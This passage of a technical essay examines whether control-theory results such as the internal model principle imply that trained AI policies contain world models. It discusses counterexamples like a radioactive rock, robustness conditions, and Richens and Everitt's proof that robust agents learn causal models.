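| Robustness | None required | Exact regulation survives small changes in the plant |
| Outside influences | States with fixed probabilities | Every signal that the exosystem's law can generate |
| Time | A single step | Continuing dynamics |
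| Regulator's information | Response may depend on the exact state | Measurements, which must include feedback of the regulated variable |
| Regulators covered | The simplest optimal ones | All linear controllers that meet the standard |
| What the model is of | The state of the regulated system | The exosystem |
| What the theorem proves | Response is a deterministic function of the state | Part of the controller's memory evolves by the exosystem's law |

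The weather-compensated heater meets the good regulator theorem's definition of a model because it keeps the outcome constant and its response is a deterministic function of the weather. It also regulates the room exactly if its parameters are right. But it has no memory that could hold a copy of anything, and the internal model principle excludes it because a small change in the heater makes the regulation inexact.

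Like the good regulator theorem, the internal model principle allows trivial models, but only when the outside signals are equally simple. A controller needs only a stored constant for a constant target, but it needs five oscillators for a target that combines five frequencies.

Conant and Ashby claimed in their abstract that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be "isomorphic with the system being regulated". Their proof does not establish such an exact correspondence. The internal model principle does in the linear case, because the controller's copy of the exosystem obeys the same equations as the exosystem, up to a change of coordinates. But this correspondence is with the source of the signals, and the controller need not model the regulated system at all.

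## What "model" means in the principle

For a linear controller, a copy of the exosystem is a part of the controller's memory that evolves by the exosystem's equations, up to a change of coordinates. Most AI systems and their surroundings aren't linear, so applying the principle to them requires a definition of "copy" that doesn't depend on matrices. *Towards an Abstract Internal Model Principle* (Wonham, 1976) proves a version for abstract automata, which consist of a set of states and a rule for moving between them. This version covers a very wide range of systems, but its definition of a model also fits some objects that nobody would call models.

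### The abstract version

Let $X$ be the set of states of the exosystem, controller and plant taken together, and let $\alpha$ be the rule that gives the next state. When the whole system is in state $x$, the controller is in state $\gamma(x)$. A subset $K$ of $X$ contains the good states, which are normally those with zero error. In his 2018 statement of the theorem, Wonham makes four assumptions:

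- Internal stability: from every starting state, the system ends up in a set $X^*$ and stays there. Within $X^*$, the state of the exosystem fixes the states of the controller and the plant.
- Perfect regulation: every state in $X^*$ is good.
- Error feedback: while the system is in a good state, the controller's next state depends only on its present state.
- Detectability: any two different states in $X^*$ lead, sooner or later, to different controller states.

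The theorem then gives the controller a unique rule of its own, $\alpha_C$, which satisfies

$$\alpha_C(\gamma(x)) = \gamma(\alpha(x))$$

for every good state $x$. In other words, reading off the controller's state and running it alone for one step gives the same result as running the whole system for one step and then reading off the controller's state. The theorem also shows that $\gamma$ is one-to-one on $X^*$. Since the exosystem's state fixes everything else there, each exosystem state has its own controller state, and the two evolve in step.

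To prove the one-to-one claim, suppose two different states in $X^*$ had the same controller state. By error feedback, their next controller states would also be the same, and so would all later ones, but detectability rules this out.

For example, suppose a target moves around a circular track of 12 squares, one square clockwise at each step. A pursuer waits on its square until the target lands there, and from then on it moves the same way. The good states are those in which the two share a square. They meet within 11 steps wherever they start, and after that the pursuer's position determines its next position. The four assumptions hold, and the one-to-one map pairs each position of the target with the same position of the pursuer. If the pursuer could no longer detect the target after they met, it would still stay with the target indefinitely, because both now move by the same rule.

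However, the error feedback condition doesn't guarantee this independence. Suppose a second pursuer also waits for the target, but then watches it and copies each of its moves. While the two share a square, one can still calculate this pursuer's next position from its present one, because the target always moves on by one. The second pursuer therefore also satisfies all four assumptions, although it couldn't follow the target blindfolded. The condition concerns what an observer could calculate from the controller's state, so it allows outside influences to cause the controller's movements.

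A one-to-one map also requires the controller to have at least as many states as the exosystem. A small controller can still meet this requirement in a large world, because the detectability condition lets one simplify that world's description. *The Internal Model Principle*, Alfred Harwood's plain-language account of the theorem, treats the condition as a rule for labelling states: two states count as different only if the controller eventually does something different after them. Wonham likewise remarks that one could drop the condition by replacing the exosystem with its "observable factor". If the controller does the same thing in all circumstances, like the boiler that always runs at full power, the relabelled world has only one state, and the controller models it trivially.

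### Which assumptions carry the conclusion

The plant is fixed in this theorem. In the linear case, a controller with extra measurements still needed the right kind of memory because the plant could change slightly. Here Wonham instead assumes that, in good states, the controller's state determines its own future.

A commenter on Harwood's account objects that the theorem seems to assume its conclusion. Each state of the whole system determines a sequence of later states. Detectability matches these sequences one-to-one with sequences of controller states, and error feedback matches the sequences of controller states with single controller states. Together, these steps give the theorem. Harwood replies that this "sounds about right", but adds that Wonham also claims the assumptions hold naturally for real controllers that work. If so, the theorem's value depends mostly on how often the assumptions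 hold.

Baltieri and colleagues separate the assumptions to see what each contributes. They start with three:

1. The environment runs by itself, the plant responds to the environment and the controller, and the controller responds to the plant.
2. From every starting state, the system eventually reaches the good states and remains in them.
3. Once the system has settled there, the controller's state determines its own next state.

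These assumptions imply that the controller has a model of the whole system, including the plant and the controller itself. Baltieri and colleagues use "model" for any simplified description that respects the dynamics, so many states of the whole system can correspond to one controller state. The controller may therefore contain very little information about the plant, and the result may not be much stronger than the linear one, in which the controller needed no model of the plant.

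To get a model of the environment alone, they need Assumption 4, which is that once the system has settled, each state of the environment occurs together with exactly one state of the whole system. They find this "hard to motivate in practice". It can fail on the circular track. Suppose the goal allows the pursuer to be either on the target's square or one square behind, and the pursuer moves on whenever it is in either position. If the target is on square 5, the pursuer may be on square 5 or square 4, depending on where they started. The pursuer's position still determines its next position, so the first three assumptions hold. But the target's position no longer determines the pursuer's, so there is no map from the environment's states to the controller's.

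Wonham's version includes Assumption 4 in its definition of internal stability. The assumption adds no further restriction for linear systems, because the effect of the starting state dies out in a stable linear loop. In the heated room, the temperature and the heating eventually depend only on the exosystem. But the effect of the starting state may persist in a trained agent that keeps a record of its past. Two copies of the agent could face the same environment with different memories and both perform perfectly.

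Assumption 3 is also strong. Baltieri and colleagues give the example of a controller that has to keep a noisy system within some margin of its target. Even while the system stays within that margin, the controller must keep reacting to the noise, so the controller's current state doesn't determine its next one. Most trained policies likewise take in new observations at every step, whether or not they are succeeding.

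### A filter that ignores its observations

Baltieri and colleagues then connect this notion of a model to *Bayesian filtering*, a way of tracking something hidden that changes over time. A Bayesian filter might track a ship in fog by keeping a probability for each possible position. It shifts these probabilities according to how ships move, and revises them whenever a radar reading arrives. Baltieri and colleagues use a simpler filter, which keeps a set of possible states without probabilities.

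They show that one can interpret every model in their sense as a filter of this kind, by taking the controller's state to stand for the set of all states of the whole system that correspond to it. An observer makes this interpretation. In the example with the looser goal, when the pursuer is on square 4, its position stands for the belief that the target is on square 4 or 5. One step later the pursuer is on square 5, which stands for the correctly updated belief that the target is on square 5 or 6.

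But it is a very limited filter, because it gains no information from its observations. Suppose the target is observed on square 5 while the pursuer is on square 4. A better filter would infer that the gap is one square and predict that the target will be on square 6 next. This one still treats both 5 and 6 as possible. Baltieri and colleagues get a consistent interpretation only by giving the filter an imprecise model of the dynamics, in which the gap could be either zero or one again at every step. If the correspondence is one-to-one, the model can be precise, because the controller's state already identifies the state of the whole system and observations add no information.

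Agents in partially observed environments need beliefs that respond to what they observe. Virgo and colleagues prove a theorem that covers both such beliefs and trivial ones like the boiler controller's. They contrast a doorstop, whose only "belief" never changes, with a detective, whose beliefs change as clues come in. They suggest that the difference lies in how "intertwined" a system is with its environment, and leave a fuller account for later work.

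In all these results, a model is a map that a theorist can define between two systems, and no part of the controller has to use that map.

### The radioactive rock

Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that the principle defines a model so permissively that the definition covers systems that don't use an internal model at all. This matters because scientists cite the principle as a proof. Thobani gives the example of a paper of advice for new robotics students that cites both the principle and the good regulator theorem as showing that learning an optimal policy entails learning a model.

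Thobani's simpler counterexample is a bicycle with a suspension spring. The terrain under the front wheel is the exosystem, the frame is the plant and the spring is the controller. The system is in a good state when the frame is level, and Thobani stipulates that the bumps shrink until the ground is flat. The spring's length follows the height of the terrain one-to-one, and Thobani checks that all four of the theorem's assumptions hold. But the spring matches the terrain only because the terrain presses on it, and nobody could use it to predict the terrain ahead. The spring resembles the pursuer that copies the target's moves.

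A defender of the principle could exclude the spring by requiring that, in good states, nothing outside the controller affects its state. Thobani's second counterexample is meant to survive this change. It is a radioactive rock on a beach, and the argument runs as follows:

1. The exosystem follows a fixed law. In this case, one wave arrives every hour, and high and low waves alternate.
2. The rock contains a clock, meaning a component that is in a different state at every moment. Its radioactivity can serve as one.
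3. The rock holds a permanent record of the exosystem's first state. If the first wave is high, it throws the rock up the beach. If the first wave is low, it drags the rock down to the seabed. The rock then stays where it is, and no later wave affects it.
4. An observer may group the rock's states, treating all those that occur together with the same wave height as a single state.
5. After this grouping, each wave height corresponds to exactly one state of the rock, and the two evolve in step. By the principle's definition, the rock contains a model of the waves.
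6. But the rock doesn't contain a model of the waves in any ordinary sense, so the definition is too permissive.

If the hours are numbered from zero, the grouping comes to this:

| Position of the rock | Wave in even hours | Wave in odd hours |
|---|---|---|
| On the beach | High | Low |
| On the seabed | Low | High |

The grouping is the suspicious step. The rock supplies the time and a record of the first wave, but the law of the waves is in the table, and the observer had to know that law to draw up the table. The same kind of rock, with enough possible resting places, would "model" any process with a fixed law if someone made the right table.

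Thobani considers whether a person could use the rock to predict the waves. Each group contains infinitely many clock states, so nobody could store a complete list of them, and Thobani sees no reason to expect a simpler way to recognize a group. This holds in general, but not for the alternating waves in the example, where a person can recognize the group by checking where the rock is and whether the hour is even or odd. Someone with a Geiger counter could therefore use this rock to predict the waves. A rock paired with a more complicated process would illustrate the argument better.

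This trick doesn't work on the linear principle, because its definition allows only linear changes of coordinates. A decaying level of radioactivity and a stored position contain no oscillation, and no linear change of coordinates will produce one.

But a pair of clocks raises a similar problem without any artificial grouping. Suppose a clock in Aberystwyth and another in Brighton both show the right time. Their states correspond one-to-one and evolve in step, so each is a model of the other by the principle's definition. Even the linear definition would count a disconnected oscillator as a copy of any exosystem with the same frequency. Yet if someone moves the hands of the Brighton clock, the Aberystwyth clock doesn't respond, so the match between them is only a correlation that intervention breaks.

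### What would exclude the rock

Thobani tests the rock only against the definition of a model, because the objection is to that definition. A further question is whether the theorem's assumptions, or stronger versions of them, would exclude the rock.

The formal condition for error feedback doesn't rule out a rock that never responds to anything, because it restricts only what the controller does in good states. Wonham's internal stability is more demanding, because it requires the system to recover from every starting state. If a beachcomber carries the rock from the beach to the seabed, its state corresponds to the wrong wave from then on. If someone turns the Aberystwyth clock back an hour, it stays an hour slow. Both examples therefore fail unless the description of the system excludes these mismatched combinations from the possible starting states.

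The bicycle spring does recover from mismatches, because the terrain pushes it to the right length whatever its length was before. We therefore need to require both that the controller recovers from mismatches and that nothing outside affects it in good states. The first pursuer meets both requirements, and so would a clock that runs by itself except when a radio signal corrects it. That clock is a much better candidate for a model than the rock, though it still might not use the time it keeps.

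Another possible requirement is that the controller act on the plant in a way that makes a difference to whether the system stays in good states. The abstract theorem doesn't require this, since the rule $\alpha$ may contain any influence of the controller on the plant or none. The requirement would exclude the rock and both clocks. It would also exclude the spring, because in Thobani's example the frame becomes level when the ground does, with or without suspension. It wouldn't exclude the pursuer that copies the target, because the pursuer's moves keep it on the right square even though it has no rule of its own.

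Structural stability is more useful here, at least in the linear case. As in the heated room example, it requires part of the controller's memory to run by itself, which rules out controllers that merely react to what they measure. It also rules out the rock when the plant needs to be driven, because the rock supplies no heat. But if the plant stays in good states by itself through every change, the rock meets the condition without doing anything.

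Wonham also sketches an abstract version with perturbations. He lets the parameters of the exosystem, the controller and the plant vary, and assumes that the variation is rich enough to take the exosystem and the plant through all of their states while the controller's state stays the same. He argues that if regulation is perfect throughout, the controller's next state can depend only on its present one. Error feedback is then a conclusion of the theorem instead of an assumption. This improves the premises, but the conclusion is still weak because the definition of a model is the same.

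Thobani points out that if the assumptions are strengthened, anyone who cites the principle has to check that they hold in the case at hand. It is fair to ask this of claims about both brains and neural networks. Wonham describes what the abstract principle captures as "only a primitive 'intelligence'", and he leaves learning and adaptation as open problems.

### Three senses of "model"

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for three different things.

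A *structural model* is a system whose states correspond to those of another so that the two evolve in step. The abstract principle yields a model of this kind. The Aberystwyth clock is a structural model of the Brighton clock, but it takes no actions, so it has no policy to infer anything from.

A *recoverable model* is one that a researcher can compute from an agent's policy, whether or not the agent uses it. Suppose the regulator that buys tickets on the next day's weather is only a look-up table, with an entry for every kind of sky and every price. A researcher can still work out the probability of cold from the prices at which it buys. But each entry is just "buy" or "decline", so the table contains no probabilities, and it makes no prediction before answering. It isn't a structural model either, because nothing in it changes in step with the weather.

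A *used model* is an internal representation that makes predictions and guides the agent's behaviour. Thobani thinks the principle's definition leaves out roughly this requirement. Thobani argues that mappings are relatively easy to come by, so the agent must be able to exploit the mapping to succeed at its task. Thobani is less strict about whether a model must be able to run without outside input, and suggests that some degree of independence may be enough. A maze solver has a used model if it chooses its route by looking up on a map where each corridor leads. Wentworth also demands a used model by requiring that a world model answer queries from a search process.

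The oscillator in the heated room is a borderline case of a used model. It follows the same law as the target temperature and its output drives the heater, so it does more than correlate with the target. But its state is an amount of heating, and the controller doesn't treat that amount as a prediction of the target temperature. Whether the oscillator counts as a used model depends on how much one requires of a prediction.

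A system may use a model that can't be recovered from its behaviour. For example, in a maze that consists of a single corridor, a solver with a detailed map makes the same moves as one that always walks forward. To tell the two solvers apart, a researcher would have to test them in a maze with more than one route or examine their internals.

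## Which condition on trained systems could replace structural stability

In the linear theory, structural stability excludes controllers that regulate the plant without an internal model. A selection theorem about trained policies needs a condition that does the same job. Four questions help to compare the candidates:

- What varies?
- What stays fixed?
- What counts as success?
- What must the policy then model?

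In the linear principle, the plant's parameters vary while the exosystem's law stays fixed. The controller succeeds if the error shrinks to zero in every case, and to do this it must model the exosystem's law. The same is true in *Controller Design for Robust Output Regulation of Regular Linear Systems* (2015), which covers a broad class of linear systems. It allows small changes to the plant, and bounded changes of any size to the operators that carry the exosystem's signals into the equations. The internal model is still a copy of the exosystem alone.

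| Condition | What varies | What stays fixed | Success | What the policy must model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural stability | The plant's parameters | The exosystem's law | Error shrinks to zero | The exosystem's law |
| Changed mechanisms | How the environment's variables affect each other | The task | Low regret after every change | Causal relations between the variables |
| Many goals | The goal | The environment | Low regret on every goal | The environment's transition probabilities |
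| Randomized physics | Masses, friction and other parameters of a simulator | The task | High average reward | Perhaps the parameters, if they affect the best action |
| Altered inputs | The observations | The environment and the task | Good performance under every small alteration | Nothing, in general |
| Altered weights | The policy's own parameters | The environment and the task | Loss stays low | Nothing, in general |

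The entries for changed mechanisms and many goals come from existing theorems. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that success at enough multi-step goals determines a model of the environment's transition probabilities. It also summarizes an earlier theorem that an agent that adapts to a large enough set of distributional shifts must have learned a causal model. Randomized physics is closest to structural stability because the plant itself varies, but a policy may learn one way of acting that works for the whole range.

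### Modelling what varies

In the linear principle, the controller must model the part that stays fixed but not the part that varies. In the causal-model theorem, the agent must instead model the mechanisms that change. The goal theorem is closer to the linear principle, because the goals vary and the agent must model the environment, which stays fixed. But that environment includes the effects of the agent's own actions, which control theorists would treat as part of the plant.

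Feedback accounts for much of this mismatch. The integrator in the heated room needs no term for the heater's strength $b$, because it keeps correcting the error. Suppose instead that the controller is given $b$ and must set the heating level once, without measuring the temperature afterwards. Its settings across all values of $b$ then have to follow $u = ar/b$, which describes how the heater affects the room.

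Varying the plant won't force a policy to model the plant if the policy can correct its errors as it goes. The task has to penalize those errors heavily or prevent the policy from correcting them.

### Small changes to inputs

An *adversarial example* is an input someone has altered slightly to make a network fail, such as a photograph with changes too faint for a person to notice. Developers can train policies to withstand such alterations. If the true observation is $o$, the policy receives $o + \eta$ and must perform well for every $\eta$ smaller than some bound $\varepsilon$.

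A policy that ignores its observations passes this test wherever the task can be done without them. Where observations are needed, a simple rule may still be enough. Suppose a heater must be on below 18 degrees and off above 22, and either setting is acceptable in between. If the thermometer may be wrong by up to 1 degree, the rule "on if the reading is below 20" always acts correctly. Robustness here requires a margin around the threshold, but not memory or prediction.

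The case for a model is stronger when the alterations hide differences that matter. Suppose the target moves one square clockwise at each step on the 12-square circular track, and a camera has to point at it using a sensor that is wrong by up to one square. If the errors are random and each reading is equally likely to be one square behind, correct or one square ahead, a camera that points at the latest reading is right a third of the time. A policy with memory can do much better by moving each old reading forward by the number of steps since it was taken, so that all the readings refer to the target's present position. These adjusted readings all fall within three neighbouring squares, and the target is in the middle one. After ten readings, there is a 96.5% chance that they include both outer squares, which is enough to determine the target's position.

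But if an adversary chooses the errors, memory stops helping. The adversary can place every reading one square ahead, which makes the readings look like accurate readings of a different target. No policy can guarantee to be closer than one square, and pointing at the latest reading guarantees being within one square. In this example, the adversarial condition therefore requires less of a policy than random noise does, even though it sounds more demanding. Memory would help against an adversary only if the possible targets drifted apart, for instance because they moved at different speeds.

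Input robustness is therefore a poor substitute for structural stability. In the random case, the policy needs the target's law of motion because single observations don't reveal the state, which can be true in any partially observed environment. Control theory also offers little support for input robustness, because an internal model can't correct a faulty measurement of the error. If the thermometer in the heated room reads 1 degree too high, the integrator holds the room at 19 degrees instead of 20.

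### Small changes to weights

A network's *weights* are the parameters that training adjusts, and its *loss* measures its errors on the training data. A *flat minimum* is a setting of the weights at which the loss stays low if the weights change slightly. This looks like structural stability, except that the changes are to the controller and not the plant.

That difference matters a great deal, because an internal model can be the part of a controller that tolerates change least. Suppose the heated room's integrator develops a slight leak:

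$$\dot u = -0.01\,u + 0.25\,(r - x).$$

With a target of 20 degrees, the room now settles at 19.8. A high-gain controller with no memory, $u = 0.25\,r + 10(r - x)$, is less sensitive to a change of this size. If its first coefficient changes by the same amount, from 0.25 to 0.26, the room settles at 20.02 degrees. Selection for flatness could therefore favour this controller, which has no internal model, over the integrator.

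Flatness also depends on the scale of a network's weights. A unit that computes $w_2 \max(0, w_1 x)$ gives the same output for every input whether $w_1 = w_2 = 1$ or $w_1 = 100$ and $w_2 = 0.01$. Adding 0.01 to $w_2$ raises the output by 1% with the first setting and doubles it with the second. A theorem would need a measure of flatness that corrects for scale. Otherwise, one network could meet the theorem's condition while another that does the same computation does not.

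Flatness does limit the information in the weights. Suppose every weight lies between −1 and 1, and the loss stays low even when all the weights change at once by up to 0.01. One could then round each weight to one of 100 values without much harm. Each weight would need fewer than 7 bits, compared with the 16 or 32 that computers commonly use, so the policy has a shorter description than its size suggests.

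A short description needn't contain a model. The regulator that buys tickets on the next day's weather could be a table with +1 for "buy" and −1 for "decline", and changing its entries by 0.01 would not alter any decision. But a limit on description length helps exclude very large tables, so flatness may be more useful as a supplement to some other condition.

### Look-up tables that perform well everywhere

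A look-up table can match any policy over a finite run, so no condition on behaviour alone can rule tables out. Adding more environments, goals or perturbations doesn't exclude them, because a table can have entries for those too. The linear principle avoids the problem by considering only linear controllers with finite-dimensional memory and requiring them to work over unlimited time.

How serious the objection is depends on whether one wants a recoverable model or a used one. Like the table that buys tickets on the next day's weather, a table that achieves enough goals contains a recoverable model but does not use it. It is therefore not a counterexample to the goal theorem, but to infer a used model, one has to exclude tables by limiting the policy's size or its training data.

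A size limit works only if the table would be larger than a transition model. Richens and colleagues experiment with an environment that has 20 states and 5 actions. It allows up to $20^{10}$ sequences of ten states, about 10 trillion, and few networks could store an entry for each. But if each goal is only to reach a given state, the current state and the goal are enough to determine a good action. The table then needs 400 entries, while a full transition model contains 2,000 probabilities, so a size limit favours the table. The tasks would have to be varied enough that the table would outgrow the model.

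A limit on training data can rule out a lookup table, because training fills in entries only for the cases it includes. If a policy trained on a million histories succeeds on new ones drawn uniformly at random from 10 trillion possibilities, it can't merely be looking them up.

Neither limit excludes every policy without a model. The maze rule "stay against the left wall" is very short and works in unfamiliar mazes that have no loops. The tasks would rule it out only if they included mazes where it fails.

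### Repairing the abstract principle

Alfred Harwood lists several further reasons why the abstract internal model principle falls short as a selection theorem for agents. Most concern things the principle leaves out, some of which other theorems already supply.

One objection is that the controller runs without input while the system is in good states. Harwood considers treating a real controller's small errors as zero, but doubts that this would work for all systems, since small errors may compound in some. The lack of input also explains why the principle can't accommodate randomness. If the target on the circular track sometimes paused at random, a pursuer that moved without input would soon lose it.

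Nayebi proves a theorem about memory that allows for continual input, chance and degrees of success. Suppose two drives end with the same speed reading. If the throttle stays where it is, the car has a 90% chance of slowing down in the next second after one drive and a 10% chance after the other. A policy must bet on whether the car will slow down. If its memory is the same after both drives, it must bet the same way, or with the same probabilities, each time. Its chance of success then averages 50%, when 90% is possible. Its regret, which is the shortfall as a fraction of the best possible chance, averages 0.44. If such pairs make up a tenth of the evaluation, a policy that never distinguishes the two drives in a pair has an average regret of at least 0.044. Any policy with lower regret must have a memory that distinguishes them in at least some pairs.

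*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the goal theorem to policies that choose actions at random and to partially observed environments. The model one can compute from a randomized policy is less accurate than the one from a deterministic policy.

In control theory, Bin and colleagues argue that controllers for uncertain nonlinear systems should aim for approximate rather than perfect regulation. In their example, a disturbance passes through a slightly curved function, and a controller could aim to remove only the main frequency from the output instead of the whole error.

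Harwood also objects that the principle yields a model only of the good states, although an agent has to reach those states from bad ones. Wonham's version assumes that the system recovers from every starting state, but recovery doesn't require a model. For example, the pursuer that waits for the target recovers within 11 steps, and until then an observer can't infer anything about the target's position from the pursuer's. A theorem could require success from bad starting states within a time limit, so that waiting would sometimes count as failure.

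The last omission is any effect of the agent's actions on its environment. Wonham compares the exosystem to an orchestra and the controller and plant to "an attentive but passive audience". The goal theorem avoids this omission, because a policy has to bring about the states that its goals specify. In Nayebi's theorem about memory, however, the environment carries out a prescribed sequence of actions, and the agent's bet has no effect on the outcome. Nayebi considers this harmless, since any agent could commit itself internally to one of two plans before acting. Still, it isn't surprising that an agent must distinguish situations if its score depends on predicting them correctly, and it is harder to establish whether it must do so when its score depends on something else.

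Theorems can repair each of these omissions, but so far they have also changed the conclusion. The linear principle shows that part of the controller evolves by the exosystem's law. The memory theorem shows only which histories an agent must distinguish, and the goal theorem shows that a model can be recovered.

### Sampled success and guaranteed success

The goal theorem assumes a limit on the agent's regret for every goal in a family. Training provides much weaker evidence than this, because it covers only some cases and fits the weights to those same cases. Tests on new cases provide better but still limited evidence. If a policy succeeds on all of 1,000 randomly chosen goals, one can be 95% confident that it fails on less than about 0.3% of goals drawn in the same way. In a family of a million equally likely goals, it could still fail completely on almost 3,000, and even one such failure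 would violate the theorem's assumption.

Richens and colleagues trained agents on random trajectories of varying length through a 20-state environment. At every length, and for goals of every depth they tried, the agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee was empty. The model they recovered was still accurate on average, and more accurate for agents that could handle longer sequences of sub-goals. The theorem's conclusion can evidently hold when its assumption fails, at least in a small, randomly generated environment.

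Nayebi's theorems instead assume a bound on average regret, which a tester can estimate from a sample. How much a low average shows depends on the choice of tests. Suppose the car is certain to slow down in 98% of the tests and certain not to in the rest. A policy that always bets on slowing down has an average regret of only 0.02, although it never distinguishes the two cases. Nayebi excludes such test sets by assuming that each of the two answers is clearly right in some minimum share of the tests.

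Developers generally choose training tasks for their usefulness, and these may not probe the environment's dynamics evenly. In a small environment, a researcher could test the dynamics directly. With 20 states, 5 actions and 50 attempts at each transition, Nayebi's test for a transition model involves about 100,000 either-or goals, few enough to try them all. Most real environments have too many states for that, so a researcher has to test a sample of goals. The estimate of regret then applies to the distribution that produced the sample, and a policy may do much worse if the distribution shifts.

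## Success in changed environments and causal models

A theorem can address distributional shift by assuming that the agent succeeds under it. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent whose regret stays low after every shift in a very large family. They prove that such an agent must have learned a causal model of its environment. By "learned" they mean that the agent's policy contains the same information as the model, so the model can be recovered from the policy. The theorem doesn't require the agent to use the model.

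### Why correlations are not enough

In a causal model, each variable has a set of direct causes, called its *parents*, and a probability for each of its values given theirs. The product of these probabilities gives the chance of any combination of values:

$$P(v_1,\dots,v_n)=\prod_i P(v_i\mid \mathrm{pa}_i).$$

We can predict the effect of forcing a variable to a particular value by deleting that variable's own factor and putting the forced value into the other factors.

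Suppose a radiator valve is open on two thirds of mornings. The room is warm on 90% of the mornings when the valve is open and on 60% of the others, which makes it warm on 80% of mornings overall. These figures could arise because the valve's state $X$ affects the room's state $Y$, which is the obvious explanation. They could also arise because the room affects the valve, for example if the valve tends to stick open in the warm and so is open on 75% of warm mornings and a third of cold ones. No record of $X$ and $Y$, however long, can distinguish these two models.

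The two causal models make different predictions about interventions. If a caretaker shuts the valve every morning, the room will be warm 60% of the time if the valve affects the room, and still 80% of the time if the room affects the valve. Now suppose the caretaker also opens the windows on a random 30% of mornings, which always makes the room cold. The chance of a warm room is then 42% if the valve affects the room and 56% if it doesn't, so the best guess is "cold" in the first case and "warm" in the second.

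### The assumptions and the theorems

Richens and Everitt build their shifts from *local interventions*, which change a variable's value by a fixed rule, $v \mapsto f(v)$, that doesn't refer to any other variable. Shutting the valve and adding 2 degrees to every temperature are both local interventions. A local intervention may also change several variables at once or hide some of the agent's observations. A *mixture* applies one of several local interventions at random with fixed probabilities, as the caretaker does with the windows.

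The theorems need two assumptions about the task:

- The decision affects the agent's score only directly, and has no influence on anything else that the score depends on. Guessing that a room is warm doesn't warm it, so the guessing task qualifies. Driving a car doesn't.
- No single policy is best for every distribution of the environment's variables. Richens and Everitt call this *domain dependence*. It fails if the agent can see everything relevant to its score. An agent that could see whether the room was warm would simply report it, and would need to know nothing about valves.

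The exact theorem concerns an agent that makes the best decision under every mixture of local interventions. For almost all environments that meet the two assumptions, the agent's decisions determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable that affects the score, directly or through other variables. These variables include those that matter only as clues for the agent.

The approximate theorem allows the agent a regret of up to $\delta$ under each shift. Regret is the best expected score minus the agent's expected score, with scores scaled from 0 to 1. One can then recover an approximate model, whose errors grow in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small.

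Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that anyone with a causal model can find the best decision after a shift, for any score that depends on the model's variables. Small errors in the model cause proportionally small regret. An agent that is robust at one task therefore has the information needed for every other task on the same variables. The theorem on goals, by contrast, recovers transition probabilities, and Richens and colleagues note that these may not determine the causal relations between variables.

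### Reading a model off an agent's guesses

The proof looks for the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose an agent scores 1 for guessing correctly whether the room is warm and 0 otherwise, and can see neither the room nor the valve. Without any intervention, it guesses "warm". Now a researcher tells it that the caretaker will open the windows with probability $q$. The chance of a warm room becomes $0.8(1-q)$, so the best guess changes to "cold" when $q$ passes 0.375. A researcher who doesn't know the figure of 0.8 can work it out from the switch:

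$$P(Y=1)=\frac{0.5}{1-q}=\frac{0.5}{0.625}=0.8 .$$

The researcher has to know how the agent is scored but doesn't need to observe the room. In Richens and Everitt's algorithm, the researcher draws $q$ at random many times and estimates the switching point from the share of draws that leave the agent's decision unchanged.

The researcher then repeats the procedure with the valve forced shut, and again with it forced open. The agent switches at $q = 0.167$ and $q = 0.444$, which correspond to probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9. Since these probabilities differ, the valve affects the room. If the room affected the valve instead, forcing the valve would not affect the room, and the agent would switch at $q = 0.375$ both times.

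The researcher can also work out from these results how often the valve is open, although the agent never guesses anything about the valve. If it is open with probability $r$, then $0.9r + 0.6(1-r) = 0.8$, so $r$ is two thirds. The general proof continues in this way. Once the researcher knows how the valve affects the room, the agent's guesses about the room also reveal what affects the valve, and so on up the chain of causes. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, an Alignment Forum post explaining the paper, gives the intuition that an agent that keeps its score high through many disturbances must take account of the causes of the score, then of the causes of those causes.

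Changing $q$ has the same effect as changing the ticket price in the example for Wentworth's repaired theorem, because the agent guesses "warm" whenever the probability of warmth exceeds $0.5/(1-q)$. The intervention on $X$ is new here, and it shows the direction of causation. Richens and Everitt describe their result as a more precise, causal version of the good regulator theorem.

As with the ticket buyer, the agent could be a look-up table, in this case one that pairs each shift with a guess.

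### How regret blurs the model

An agent with a regret of up to 0.05 may make the worse guess when the two guesses' chances of success differ by at most 0.05, which happens when the chance of a warm room is between 0.475 and 0.525. So if the agent switches at $q = 0.375$, the researcher can conclude only that the original probability was between $0.475/0.625 = 0.76$ and $0.525/0.625 = 0.84$.

The recovered graph may lack some weak causes, but it contains no false ones, because Richens and Everitt's procedure leaves out every arrow it can't establish. Suppose the room were warm 82% of the time with the valve open and 78% with it shut. At this level of regret, the ranges of the two estimates would overlap and the researcher couldn't tell whether the valve had any effect, so the procedure would leave out the valve's arrow.

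Errors can also grow as the researcher works back up the chain. With the original figures and a regret of 0.05, the probability of warmth is between 0.57 and 0.63 with the valve shut, and between 0.855 and 0.945 with it open. Combined with the range of 0.76 to 0.84, these give a probability between 0.41 and 0.95 that the valve is open. Other mixtures could narrow this somewhat. The theorem guarantees that the error is proportional to the regret when the regret is small, but the constant may be large because the calculation divides by the strength of each causal link.

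Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 environments, each with two binary variables that the agent couldn't see. The probabilities, scoring rule and direction of causation were random. They simulated the agent instead of training one. Its regret bound was a percentage of the difference in expected score between its two decisions before any shift. In the example of the warm room, 30% would be a regret of 0.18. With a bound of 30%, the method still found the correct causal structure in about 90% of the environments, compared with 50% for random guessing. The errors in the graph and the probabilities appeared to grow less than proportionally with the regret.

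This is encouraging, but the simulated agent's mistakes were especially harmless. It chose at random whenever the regret bound permitted either decision, so its mistakes fell equally on both sides of the true switching point, and averaging over many draws mostly cancelled them. Averaging wouldn't correct a consistent bias. If an agent always switched as early as a regret of 0.05 allows, every draw would point to a probability of 0.76. Trained networks may well have biases like this.

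### How much the premises demand

The agent in the theorem receives a description of each shift before it decides. Richens and Everitt compare it to a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't experiment on the patients to learn its effects. They argue that being told the shift only makes the task easier. An agent that could manage without the description could also ignore it if given one, so the harder task requires all the knowledge that the easier one does.

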